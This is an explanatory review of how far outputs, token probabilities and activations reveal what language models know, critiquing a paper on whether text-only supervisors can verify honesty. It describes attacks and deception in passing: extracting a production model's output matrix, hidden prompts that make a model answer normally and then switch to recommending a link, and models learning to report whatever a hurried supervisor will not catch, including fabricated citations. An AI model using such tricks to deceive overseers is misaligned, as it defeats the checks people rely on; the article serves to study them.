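# Epistemic observability in language models: what outputs reveal about what a model knows

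## What it means for a model to know something, and what an observer can see

Epistemic observability is the question of how far an outsider can tell, from a language model's output, what the model knows, doubts and has concluded. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer as an assistant would. A model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and its internal numbers can carry information that never reaches the reader. Machine-learning researchers care about the question because users and auditors have to decide how far to trust an answer. Philosophers care because it isn't obvious what "knows" means for a system like this. How much an outsider can tell depends heavily on how much of the model they can inspect.

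*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) put the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model whose weights Google has published. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW builds a car engine that is also called the B58. Four observers of that exchange would learn different things.

An observer who gets one text answer most likely reads "BMW", and can't tell a firm conviction from a coin flip.

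Gemma gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, so an observer who asks the question a hundred times would see about 76 BMWs and one Volvo, or perhaps no Volvos. The researchers drew 1,000 answers, which included "Volvo" but not "Volvo Buses".

A language model gives each token (a word or word piece) a probability of coming next. An observer with these token probabilities can read off the 0.761 and the 0.012 without sampling. This observer can also look up answers that never appear, such as "Volvo Buses", which has a probability close to zero.

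An observer with access to a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, can train a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations, here whether a proposed answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on other questions, then ran Gemma on the bus question with each candidate answer. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW" 0.024. Only an observer with access to the activations would have ranked the correct answer first, though one hand-picked question doesn't show how often that happens.

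### From activations to a word

Each of these observation levels corresponds to a stage in how the model produces an answer. The model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists, partly by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that the next-token prediction depends only on the last layer's list at the last position. We call this list the last state, h.

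What remains is short arithmetic, which Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) set out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The model multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit:

ℓ = Wh

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

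The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

No step in this chain can add information about what the model knows. Someone who holds h and W can compute the scores and probabilities and sample as many answers as they like, so they can use any method that guesses the model's knowledge from a sampled word, and they may also have better ones. The random draw adds only chance. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives the argument for yes/no questions. If the model may choose only between YES and NO, its answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. A positive gap gives YES and a negative gap gives NO. This reduces the thousands of numbers in h to one number, and then to its sign. By a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell,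 the best possible guess about what the model knows can't improve at either step.

The words "best possible" matter because a real observer has limited skill, and may well find a fact easier to read in a late layer than in an early one, after the layers in between have made it more accessible. If the observer's skill is unlimited, saying that the activations contain some information tells us almost nothing, because the last state in principle determines the entire prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different prompts lead a standard model to different last states. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. The guarantee can fail if someone rounds the numbers coarsely or gives two tokens identical starting lists.

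But the theorem also covers a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Its last state determines the question, and the question determines the right answer, so a sufficiently powerful reader could recover the answer from that state. Nobody would say the network knows the answer, since the reader supplies it. Researchers avoid this problem by keeping the reader simple. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold.

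### What the scores give away

An observer who sees the probabilities of all tokens, and who has the matrix W, can recover the last state. Write w_i for the row of W that belongs to token i. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

log p_i = w_i · h − c

where c is the same for every token. Pick any token as a reference, call it token 0, and subtract:

log p_i − log p_0 = (w_i − w_0) · h

The observer knows the left side and the bracket on the right, so each token gives one linear equation in the unknown entries of h. If h has d entries, d independent equations are enough to solve for it. Finlayson and colleagues use a last state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, chosen to match an older OpenAI model, which gives about 24 times as many equations as unknowns. Softmax discards only the shared constant c, so the observer can recover h with ordinary linear algebra.

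Commercial providers don't publish W, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an outsider with enough outputs can work it out up to a change of basis. For any invertible matrix G, the product Wh equals (WG)(G⁻¹h), so the outsider can't tell the two versions apart from the outputs alone and ends up with G⁻¹h instead of h. With labelled examples, they could still train a linear probe on G⁻¹h, because any weighted sum of the entries of h is also a weighted sum of the entries of G⁻¹h. They couldn't reuse a probe that someone else had trained on h itself, and they still can't see the earlier layers.

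A single sampled token carries far less information than the model's full output probabilities. A token sampled from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Repeated sampling recovers the probabilities slowly. After 100 samples, an estimate of a 0.76 probability is typically off by about 0.04, and an answer with probability 0.001 has a 90% chance of not having appeared.

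An observer who has the probabilities can also compute token entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which measures how spread out they are. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is 0.14 bits. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which can differ from uncertainty about the fact. For example, a model that splits its probability between "NYC" and "New York City" has high entropy even though both answers name the same city.

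In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives at each level. They showed pictures of simple coloured objects to three models that accept images, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was in the picture. They then trained linear probes to predict the object's colour from different parts of the model. With eight colours, guessing scores 0.12. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the activations scored 0.85. A probe on just two token scores, in effect those for yes and no, reached only 0.14, but a probe on some 30 to 40 token scores reached 0.84, nearly the same as the probe on the activations.

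Part of this is unsurprising, because the question often mentioned the colour ("is there a blue sphere?"). The researchers found that attributes the question left out were also readable, though less accurately. Details of the rest of the picture were harder to read. A probe that estimated the number of other objects was off by 0.60 on average from the activations and by 1.51 from the 30 to 40 scores, compared with 2.00 for a baseline guess. These probes measure what information the activations and scores contain, but they can't show whether the model used it.

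Few outsiders get even that many scores from a commercial model. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google gives developers the 20 most probable tokens, OpenAI gives no token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never given any. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that several other OpenAI models expose the top 20. When they hid everything below the top 20 in their experiment, the best colour score for Qwen fell to 0.48, well above chance but far below 0.85. An observer can have access to everything in a model with published weights.

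### What "knows" can mean

Suppose an observer does see everything. There is still the question of what they are looking for, and people who work on this disagree.

On one view, knowledge is a stable disposition, and a model knows a fact if it gives the right answer however you phrase the question. The best reasons for this view are that anyone can test for the disposition with text alone and that users rely on it. A single right answer isn't enough to show knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, then complete a wordier version of the same sentence with Hamburg.

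Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests. They tried several on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. On the strictest definition, due to Crispin Sartwell, a believer must also believe whatever follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it, so the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. On a more practical definition, from J. L. Austin, the belief only has to lead mostly to correct predictions about relevant matters, and the model passes. It also passes if knowledge is true belief with a justification, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are mammals. The strictest definition seems too strict to me, or at least to common sense, because plenty of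 people who know what a platypus is would say that mammals don't lay eggs.

Under the disposition view, Gemma doesn't know who makes the Volvo B58, and a model that has an answer but withholds it doesn't know that answer either. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by defining knowledge as ranking correct answers above plausible wrong ones, which lets them apply the same measure to outputs and activations.

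Herrmann and Levinstein go further inside. They ask for an internal representation of truth: some pattern in the activations that marks a sentence as true or false, and that the model draws on when it produces text. Their reason is practical. To find out what a person believes, you can offer bets and watch which ones they take. A language model can't collect the winnings, and it isn't clear that it has preferences at all. On the other hand, a researcher with the weights can read and alter every number in it, which nobody can do with a person. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree:

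- Accuracy: the representation should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should give consistent verdicts on a sentence, its negation and its paraphrases.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the model's output should depend on it.

Herrmann and Levinstein need all four standards because a probe can satisfy one and still have found something other than belief. On test sentences with clear answers, "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". They had earlier examined another team's probes, which were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%. Use is the hardest standard to check. Researchers can flip the pattern thought to represent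 truth from true to false and see whether the model's answers get worse, but this works best on simple true-or-false questions. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets the standards. If none does, they think talk of a model's beliefs would not be very useful.

Others deny that models know anything. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model only predicts sequences. This argument has real force, because a high probability for "Paris" after "The capital of France is" on its face describes only which word tends to come next in text, and text contains plenty of falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument wrongly infers how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans came to track the truth, at least in some domains, because it helped them reproduce. This reply seems right, but it only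 removes a reason for denial. Showing that a given model tracks the truth takes experiments. Even then, a denier can accept the results and read "the model knows" as "a correct answer can be obtained from the model by a particular method".

Specialists disagree about whether language models know anything. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% thought that language models don't know anything at present and 11% thought they do. Of the computer scientists, 31% thought they don't and 34% thought they do. Most philosophers (62%) and computer scientists (57%) agreed with a definition on which knowledge must come from aiming at the truth. That definition is hard to apply with only text to go on, because it concerns how the model arrived at its answer.

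### Having a fact, being sure, and getting there

Whether a model has a fact, how sure it is, and how it reached its answer are separate questions, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Gemma was fairly sure of "BMW" and was wrong. It probably mixed up the bus and the engine, but the answer probabilities and probe scores don't establish that. How a model reached its answer matters most when the answer is hard to check. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. Its stated reasons could be sensible even if the recommendation rested on race or gender.

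For the second target, the basic notion is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, its answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

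Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over individual answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It rewards honest reporting of confidence, because someone who believes a claim to degree q and announces x expects a penalty of q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x², which is smallest when x = q.

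AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1.0 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to score higher.

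A well-calibrated confidence score doesn't necessarily rank right answers above wrong ones, and a score that ranks them perfectly can be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. A score that assigns 0.60 to every answer is perfectly calibrated on this set but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A score that assigns 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one ranks them perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since every answer scored 0.95 is wrong.

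| | Flat score (always 0.60) | Inflated score (0.99 or 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, bins 0.1 wide | 0 | 0.374 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.361 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't be used to find the mistakes because it is the same for every answer. The inflated score separates all the mistakes from the right answers, but someone who took its values literally would expect nearly ten out of ten answers to be right. The flat score has the better Brier score. However, an auditor with some labelled answers could correct the inflated score by setting a cut-off at 0.97, whereas no cut-off or rescaling can make a constant score rank answers.

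A high AUROC doesn't show that a model has the facts, either. Researchers usually pool answers to many different questions, so a score can reach a high AUROC just by being low on hard questions and high on easy ones. Such a score is a sign of uncertainty, which belongs to the second target. Gekhman and colleagues add that a model may recognise that a single answer is wrong without knowing the right one. They compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions can't affect the result.

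## A proof that text alone cannot certify honesty

Most chatbot users see only one text answer. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that these users cannot reliably tell an honest model from one that invents plausible answers, whatever the model's size or training. They offer two theorems, a lemma about stacks of judges, and an experiment in which token entropy identified bad answers better than text length did. The theorems follow from their assumptions, and the proof checker Lean confirms most of the formal steps. But some of the assumptions are very strong, and the theorems show much less than the headline claim.

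### The definition of honesty

Mason and Anand start from the system's internal state S, which includes activations, retrieved documents, notes and anything else present while the model answers. An observation model is a function O that maps S to what the observer receives. Under text-only observation, O(S) = r, where r is the response text. An interface that also returns token probabilities has a different O, and Mason and Anand don't intend their impossibility results to cover it.

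The language model is a policy π, and π(r | q) is the probability that it gives response r to question q. One available response is to abstain, written ⊥. A question can have an answer in one possible world and none in another. Mason and Anand call a policy epistemically honest in a world w, with margin ε, if it meets two conditions:

- If q has a verifiable answer in w, the policy gives a correct response with probability at least 1 − ε.
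- If q has no such answer in w, the policy abstains with probability at least 1 − ε.

This is an odd definition of honesty. People normally call a speaker honest for saying what they believe, but the definition doesn't mention beliefs. Someone who admits to having forgotten the capital of Burkina Faso doesn't count as honest, because the question has an answer. The definition requires a model to answer every answerable question correctly and recognise every unanswerable one, so it's not surprising that nothing satisfies it.

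### One question in two worlds

Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A, Dr. Yamamoto published such a study, and the honest response is to report its conclusion. In world B there is no such researcher and no such study, so the honest response is to abstain. Theorem 1 is that no policy that sees only the question can be honest in both worlds if ε is below 0.5. The proof is short:

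1. The policy depends only on q, so it gives the same probabilities in both worlds.
2. Honesty in world A requires π(correct answer | q) ≥ 1 − ε.
3. Honesty in world B requires π(⊥ | q) ≥ 1 − ε.
4. Answering and abstaining are different responses, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. But they would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1.

At ε = 0.1, for example, the policy would have to answer 90% of the time and abstain 90% of the time.

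The proof is valid, but the observer function O doesn't appear in any step. The theorem limits what one policy can do with one question, so it would still hold if the observer had the weights, the activations and the whole training set. It applies equally to a librarian who has never heard of Dr. Yamamoto and isn't allowed to look anything up. Theorem 1 therefore can't support a conclusion about what a text-only supervisor can verify.

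Extra signals don't get around this problem either, which is a problem for the remedy that Mason and Anand propose. They want providers to adopt a "tensor interface", which returns by-products of the computation, such as the entropy at each token, along with the text. But when a fixed model gets the same question about Dr. Yamamoto in both worlds, every activation, score and entropy is the same, so an observer who saw all of them still couldn't tell world A from world B. Evidence that distinguishes the two has to come from outside the model, for instance through a search.

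Mason and Anand partly accept this. They say that the escape from Theorem 1 comes from what they call state exteriority, meaning that the system must consult something outside itself while answering. Elsewhere, though, they write that the impossibility still holds with retrieval and tool use as long as the system outputs only text. That can't be right, because a policy that reads retrieved documents no longer depends on q alone, so step 1 fails. They grant in the next subsection that such a policy could behave differently in the two worlds.

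Training also matters, because developers train a model on text from the world they live in. If Dr. Yamamoto did publish the study, the paper or something that cites it may well be in the training data, in which case the model in world A will have different weights from the model in world B. These are two policies, and the theorem allows each to be honest in its own world. The theorem rules out honesty, in this demanding sense, about facts that left no trace in the training data or the prompt.

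Mason and Anand seem to be making a claim about two states of the model. In their informal discussion, the model either has grounded knowledge and reports it, or lacks that knowledge and makes something up, and it can produce the same fluent sentence in both cases. An observer with access to the internals might be better able to tell the cases apart, since the internal states can differ. Someone who has only the sentence, and no way to check it, can't be certain which case produced it.

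But lacking certainty is different from lacking evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer r is grounded are

P(grounded | r) / P(invented | r) = [P(r | grounded) / P(r | invented)] × [P(grounded) / P(invented)]

The text carries no evidence only if the first ratio on the right is 1 for every answer the model might give. If models tend to write longer answers when they invent things, as Mason and Anand report, then the ratio isn't always 1. Experiments are needed to measure how far it departs from 1.

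### What a supervisor can teach

Theorem 2 is meant to show that letting the model look things up doesn't solve the problem in Theorem 1, because nobody could train the model to use the results honestly.

The model is now a policy π(r | q, d) that also receives documents d. A supervisor rewards its answers, but has a budget B for checking each one. The supervisor learns whether an answer is correct if checking it takes no more than B, and otherwise sees only the question and the answer. Mason and Anand argue that checking often exceeds the budget because the claims in a long answer depend on one another, so the number of connections to check grows faster than the number of claims. This is plausible for exhaustive checking, though a supervisor who finds one fake reference can stop checking.

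Now suppose the model gives a plausible answer about Dr. Yamamoto's study that's too expensive to check in either world. The argument then goes:

1. The supervisor sees the same thing in both worlds.
2. The reward depends only on what the supervisor sees, so it's the same in both worlds.
3. The training update depends only on the observation and the reward, so it's the same too.
4. With identical updates, the model can't learn to give this answer in world A and abstain in world B.

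Steps 1 and 2 are fine. Step 3 is false for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the update after a response is roughly

Δθ ∝ R · ∇ log π(r | q, d)

with θ standing for the model's parameters and R for the reward. The reward is the same in both worlds, but the gradient depends on the documents, and the documents differ. The Lean proof doesn't catch this because it takes step 3 as an input. It also stops at equal updates. Mason and Anand say in an appendix that the further step, from equal updates to the impossibility of learning honesty, is informal.

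Step 4 has a larger gap. Even if feedback on the Yamamoto question teaches the model nothing, the model may have learned what to do from other questions. Suppose it answers with probability σ(a + bx), where σ is the logistic function and x is 1 if a retrieved document supports the answer and 0 if none does. Suppose the supervisor can check answers about famous scientists, and rewards the model for giving supported answers and for abstaining when the search found nothing. Training would push b up and a down, say to a = −3 and b = 6. The model then answers the Yamamoto question 95% of the time in world A, where the search turns up the study, and 5% of the time in world B. It satisfies the definition of honesty with a margin of 0.05, even though the supervisor has never checked an answer about Dr. Yamamoto.

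So Theorem 2 works only if nothing that a model learns on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. Mason and Anand don't defend this assumption, and it's very implausible as a general claim about neural networks. Still, carry-over isn't guaranteed. A model could learn to report what its documents support or to report whatever the supervisor won't catch, and both policies get the maximum reward on every question the supervisor checks, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns. This ambiguity is central to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows where nobody can check. The ambiguity is a good reason to distrust a model's behaviour on uncheckable questions, but it's far from a proof that no training method could produce honesty.

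A supervisor could also reward the model for abstaining whenever an answer would take too much effort to check. The model would then abstain in both worlds, which does not meet the definition in world A but misleads nobody. Mason and Anand respond that supervisors typically prefer a plausible answer to an abstention. This may well be true, but they give no data.

The scope is also strange, because Theorem 2 is about training updates, but Mason and Anand restrict their results to supervision of deployed models, where time is short. They exclude training in which human annotators can spend as long as they like on each example. The theorem therefore covers only something like a product that keeps learning from its users' hurried ratings.

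### Judges on top of judges

Mason and Anand's lemma shows that if one judge can't tell a real answer from an invented one, adding more judges doesn't help when each works only from what the previous one passed on. Let Obs₁ be what the first judge sees. Then Obs₂ = f₁(Obs₁), Obs₃ = f₂(Obs₂) and so on, so two cases that look the same to the first judge look the same to every later judge. For example, if the first judge reads the same answer about Dr. Yamamoto in both worlds and writes "plausible, 8 out of 10", someone who reads only that note can't tell the worlds apart.

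This is correct, and the same principle implies that no later stage of a model's computation can add information about what the model knows. Mason and Anand describe the functions as deterministic even when the judges score at random, which is slightly inaccurate, but random scoring doesn't add information either.

But hardly anyone would arrange judges this way. A second judge normally reads the original answer and may know things the first one didn't. A specialist in mitochondria, for example, might know that the study doesn't exist. Mason and Anand say in a remark that the lemma doesn't cover arrangements where a later judge reads the original answer, which include the best-performing method in their experiment.

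The proof also assumes that judges can't question the model. A judge who could would ask which journal published the study and who the co-authors were, then ask again in a fresh conversation. A model that is making up its answers may well name a different journal the second time. It might also invent the same details every time, so this test gives evidence but no guarantee. The test still needs only text, so the theorems and the lemma don't cover an observer who reads only text but can keep asking questions.

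### The entropy experiment

Mason and Anand also wrote a formal model of their tensor interface and checked by computer that no plausible lie gets past the judge in that model. The proof works because the model labels every answer with its source and assumes that invented answers carry different labels from real ones. Real token entropy is a much messier signal, so the experiment matters more than this proof.

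The experiment tested four small open models (OLMo-3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B) on 200 questions. Of the questions, 100 had answers, including 20 about true but unlikely-sounding facts, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The other 100 had no answers because they were about fictional people and papers, historical events that never happened, made-up citations, or things nobody could know, such as the future. A response counted as correct if it gave the right answer or, on an unanswerable question, declined to give one. Of the 800 responses, 75.8% were correct.

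The researchers then imagined an auditor who can check only 10, 20 or 30% of responses and replaces any invented answer they find with an abstention. The auditor could choose responses by length, since invented answers tend to be wordier, or by the mean and variance of token entropy over the response. A combined method used entropy for most questions and checked whether citations existed.

These accuracies mean little without knowing what random checking and perfect foresight would achieve. Assume that checks are always accurate, that every wrong response the auditor checks becomes correct, and that all other responses stay the same. If the auditor checks a random fraction b of the responses, it corrects on average the same fraction of the 24.2% that are wrong, so accuracy is 75.8 + 24.2b percent. An auditor with perfect foresight checks only wrong responses, so accuracy rises by one percentage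 point for every 1% of responses checked until no errors remain.

| How the auditor chooses | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with citation look-up | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Perfect foresight | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

Entropy finds errors better than chance does, but it still misses many. When an auditor checked 10% of the responses, or 80 of them, about 47 of those chosen by entropy were wrong, compared with 27 chosen by length and 19 chosen at random. Checking the 30% chosen by entropy would have caught about 60% of the errors, while a perfect selection of the same size would have caught all of them.

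The advantage over length is less impressive, at between 20 and 31 responses out of 800, and Mason and Anand give no error bars. The four models answered the same 200 questions and their entropies rose and fell together (the rank correlation between models was 0.762), so the 800 responses provide less evidence than 800 independent ones would. Qwen3 4B, one of the four models tested, also graded the difficult cases, and one of the researchers disagreed with the automatic grades on 5 of 80 responses. At that rate about 50 of the 800 grades would be wrong, though these errors could have created entropy's lead only if they favoured entropy.

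The comparison between entropy and response length also has a problem. Mason and Anand balanced the test set so that, within each category of question, right and wrong responses had similar lengths. They did this to stop a judge from exploiting length, but it also made length less useful for telling right responses from wrong ones, which weakened the method they were comparing entropy against.

Entropy reaches an AUROC of 0.757, against 0.63 for length and at most 0.70 for any combination of text features. This score measures how well entropy separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, whatever the model replied, rather than how well it separates wrong responses from right ones. A response that correctly declines to discuss a fictional syndrome is grouped with one that invents symptoms for it. Entropy can therefore score well just by tracking the type of question.

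Mason and Anand repeated the test on five more models, from Gemma 3n up to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, using only the five most probable tokens at each position. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. The rank correlation between models fell to 0.36, so uncertainty tended to be high on different questions in different models. These results are better evidence that the signal exists in larger models, but the same reservation about what the AUROC measures applies.

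### Where entropy goes wrong

Entropy failed on citations because it was lower for fake references than for real ones. The models produced fake references fluently because the format is easy to imitate, but they were less sure of the specific details that real references need. An auditor using entropy would have used the budget to check the real ones, so the combined method looks up citations instead, although at the 10% level it did slightly worse than entropy alone.

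This failure undermines Mason and Anand's explanation of why entropy works. They argue that text is easy to fake while entropy is a by-product of the computation, so ordinary training can't change a model's entropy without also affecting whether it's right. But mathematically, entropy can change while the answers stay the same. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy is 0.84 bits. Multiplying both scores by five changes the probabilities to 0.993 and 0.007 and lowers the entropy to 0.06 bits. The most probable token is the same, so a model that always picks it gives the same answers. Mason and Anand leave open whether someone could deliberately train a model to break the link between entropy and correctness.

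The figure captions are also inconsistent. One describes plausible inventions as high in entropy, and another describes invented responses as lower in entropy than real ones. An auditor who relied on the wrong caption would check the wrong responses.

Entropy is also a poor signal when a model refuses honestly. A model trained to decline unanswerable questions says "I don't know" with low entropy, just as it states a familiar fact. Mason and Anand conclude that the signal will get worse as models become more honest. This is partly an artefact of their measure, which tests how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions. If a model correctly answered all 100 answerable questions and firmly declined the other 100, the AUROC could be 0.5, but there would be no errors to find. The greater concern is a model that declines most unanswerable questions and invents answers to the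 rest, because the experiment doesn't establish whether entropy could be used to detect those invented answers.

The most important omission is a comparison with stronger methods. One is P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Like entropy, it needs token probabilities. Another is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree, which needs only text. Mason and Anand cite work on both, and call a version of repeated sampling the most sophisticated text-based approach so far, but they tested neither. They did ask models how confident they were, and found that higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy. The experiment shows that entropy beats a word count, which isn't evidence that an observer limited to text has no good options.

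### What providers hand over

Mason and Anand's claim that outsiders depend on the provider is better supported. If users receive only text, only the company that runs the model can examine anything else. Access has shrunk recently, even compared with the 20 most probable tokens Google used to offer.

Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for developers, recommended averaging the log-probabilities of an answer to judge how well retrieved documents support the answer. Newer models no longer return log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked if this was a bug, and the reply was that the change is intended for Gemini 3 models.

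According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, has that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents how to call Claude using OpenAI's software, marks both settings for requesting log-probabilities as "ignored".

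Partial access to token probabilities may not be enough to compute entropy. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that with reasoning switched off they could get the probability of each token the model chose, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.6. If one other token has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the 0.4 is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000, the entropy is about 7.6 bits. The chosen token's probability is still a useful measure of confidence, but Mason and Anand's method needs more.

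### Hidden memory

In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs determine its internal state. A car's speedometer readings, for example, don't determine its position, since two cars on different roads can show the same speeds all day. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models are observable in this sense. The title comes from the paper's half-joking argument that unobservable internal states would fit a revised version of the American Psychological Association's definition of feelings.

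They describe a model as a loop. Let x(t) be the last c tokens of text, where c is the length of the model's context window. Then

y(t) = φ(x(t)), u(t) = π(y(t))

where φ is the network, y(t) is the internal activity it produces, π is now the rule that picks a token, and u(t) is the token it picks. The model drops the oldest token from x, appends u(t) and goes round again. Everything in x is either the prompt or the model's own output. An observer who knows the prompt therefore knows x at every step, and one who doesn't will know it after watching c tokens go by. Since φ is a fixed function, x determines the activations. Liu and colleagues conclude that an ordinary language model with no hidden prompt is observable, because only one internal trajectory is compatible with the text.

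This is compatible with Mason and Anand's conclusion, though it looks like the opposite. Getting the activations from the text means running φ, which requires the weights. Someone with the weights and the full transcript can recompute every activation and token probability, so observing only the text doesn't limit them. A user of a commercial model can't do this. The activations also wouldn't show whether Dr. Yamamoto exists.

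The result no longer holds when the model has input that the user can't see. Most commercial chatbots have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation. Liu and colleagues tested the simplest case, a hidden prompt one token long, on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They tried 100 different hidden tokens with the same user prompt, had the model always choose its most probable next token, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden tokens that led to identical text made up 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B.

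They also gave the models a crude memory, which fed a blend of the m most probable next tokens back in through a hidden slot. The observer knew how the memory started but not the value of m, which was between 1 and 20. With GPT-2, about 80% of the settings produced the same text, and with LLaMA-2-7B about 30% did.

These percentages probably overstate how much a company could hide from a determined user. A single stray token often has little effect on what a model writes, while real system prompts are long and meant to change its behaviour. Always picking the most probable token also hides small differences that token probabilities would reveal. When the researchers optimised a user prompt to expose the hidden token in GPT-2, the largest indistinguishable group shrank to 1% of the possibilities. That group still contained more than one possibility, so the model wasn't observable in the strict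 sense.

Hidden input matters most when its effects appear late. Liu and colleagues searched for hidden prompts, made of arbitrary numbers rather than words, that would make a model write its usual text for a while and then switch to text they had chosen. The search took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards and did not change the model's weights. When they asked LLaMA-2-7B if large language models are dangerous, it began with the same bland definition with or without the hidden prompt, so a reader of the first sentences could not have known whether the prompt was there. With the prompt, the model went on to recommend a link.

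Some commercial models now carry hidden memory between turns. According to OpenAI, its models from GPT-5.6 onwards can reuse their reasoning from earlier in a conversation, and GPT-5.6 does so by default. For developers who don't want the company to store their conversations, OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer can't read but sends back with the next message. The visible conversation therefore no longer determines the model's state, and even someone who had the weights couldn't recompute the activations behind the next answer without OpenAI's key.

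## Asking a model how confident it is

A user who sees only a model's text can still ask how sure it is, and any chatbot will reply with a number or a phrase. How informative the reply is depends on the model. Strong recent models tend to give higher numbers to their right answers than to their wrong ones, while many small models report near-certainty about everything. Mason and Anand found four small models that reported the most confidence when they were wrong.

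### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the later work starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). This Anthropic study mainly tested models of up to 52 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave the options matched how often those options were correct. But when "none of the above" replaced the last option, accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

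Next, the models judged their own answers. After a model answered a question, a new prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to "True".

With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually sat near 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than their own, probably because a model's own mistakes are answers it already treated as plausible.

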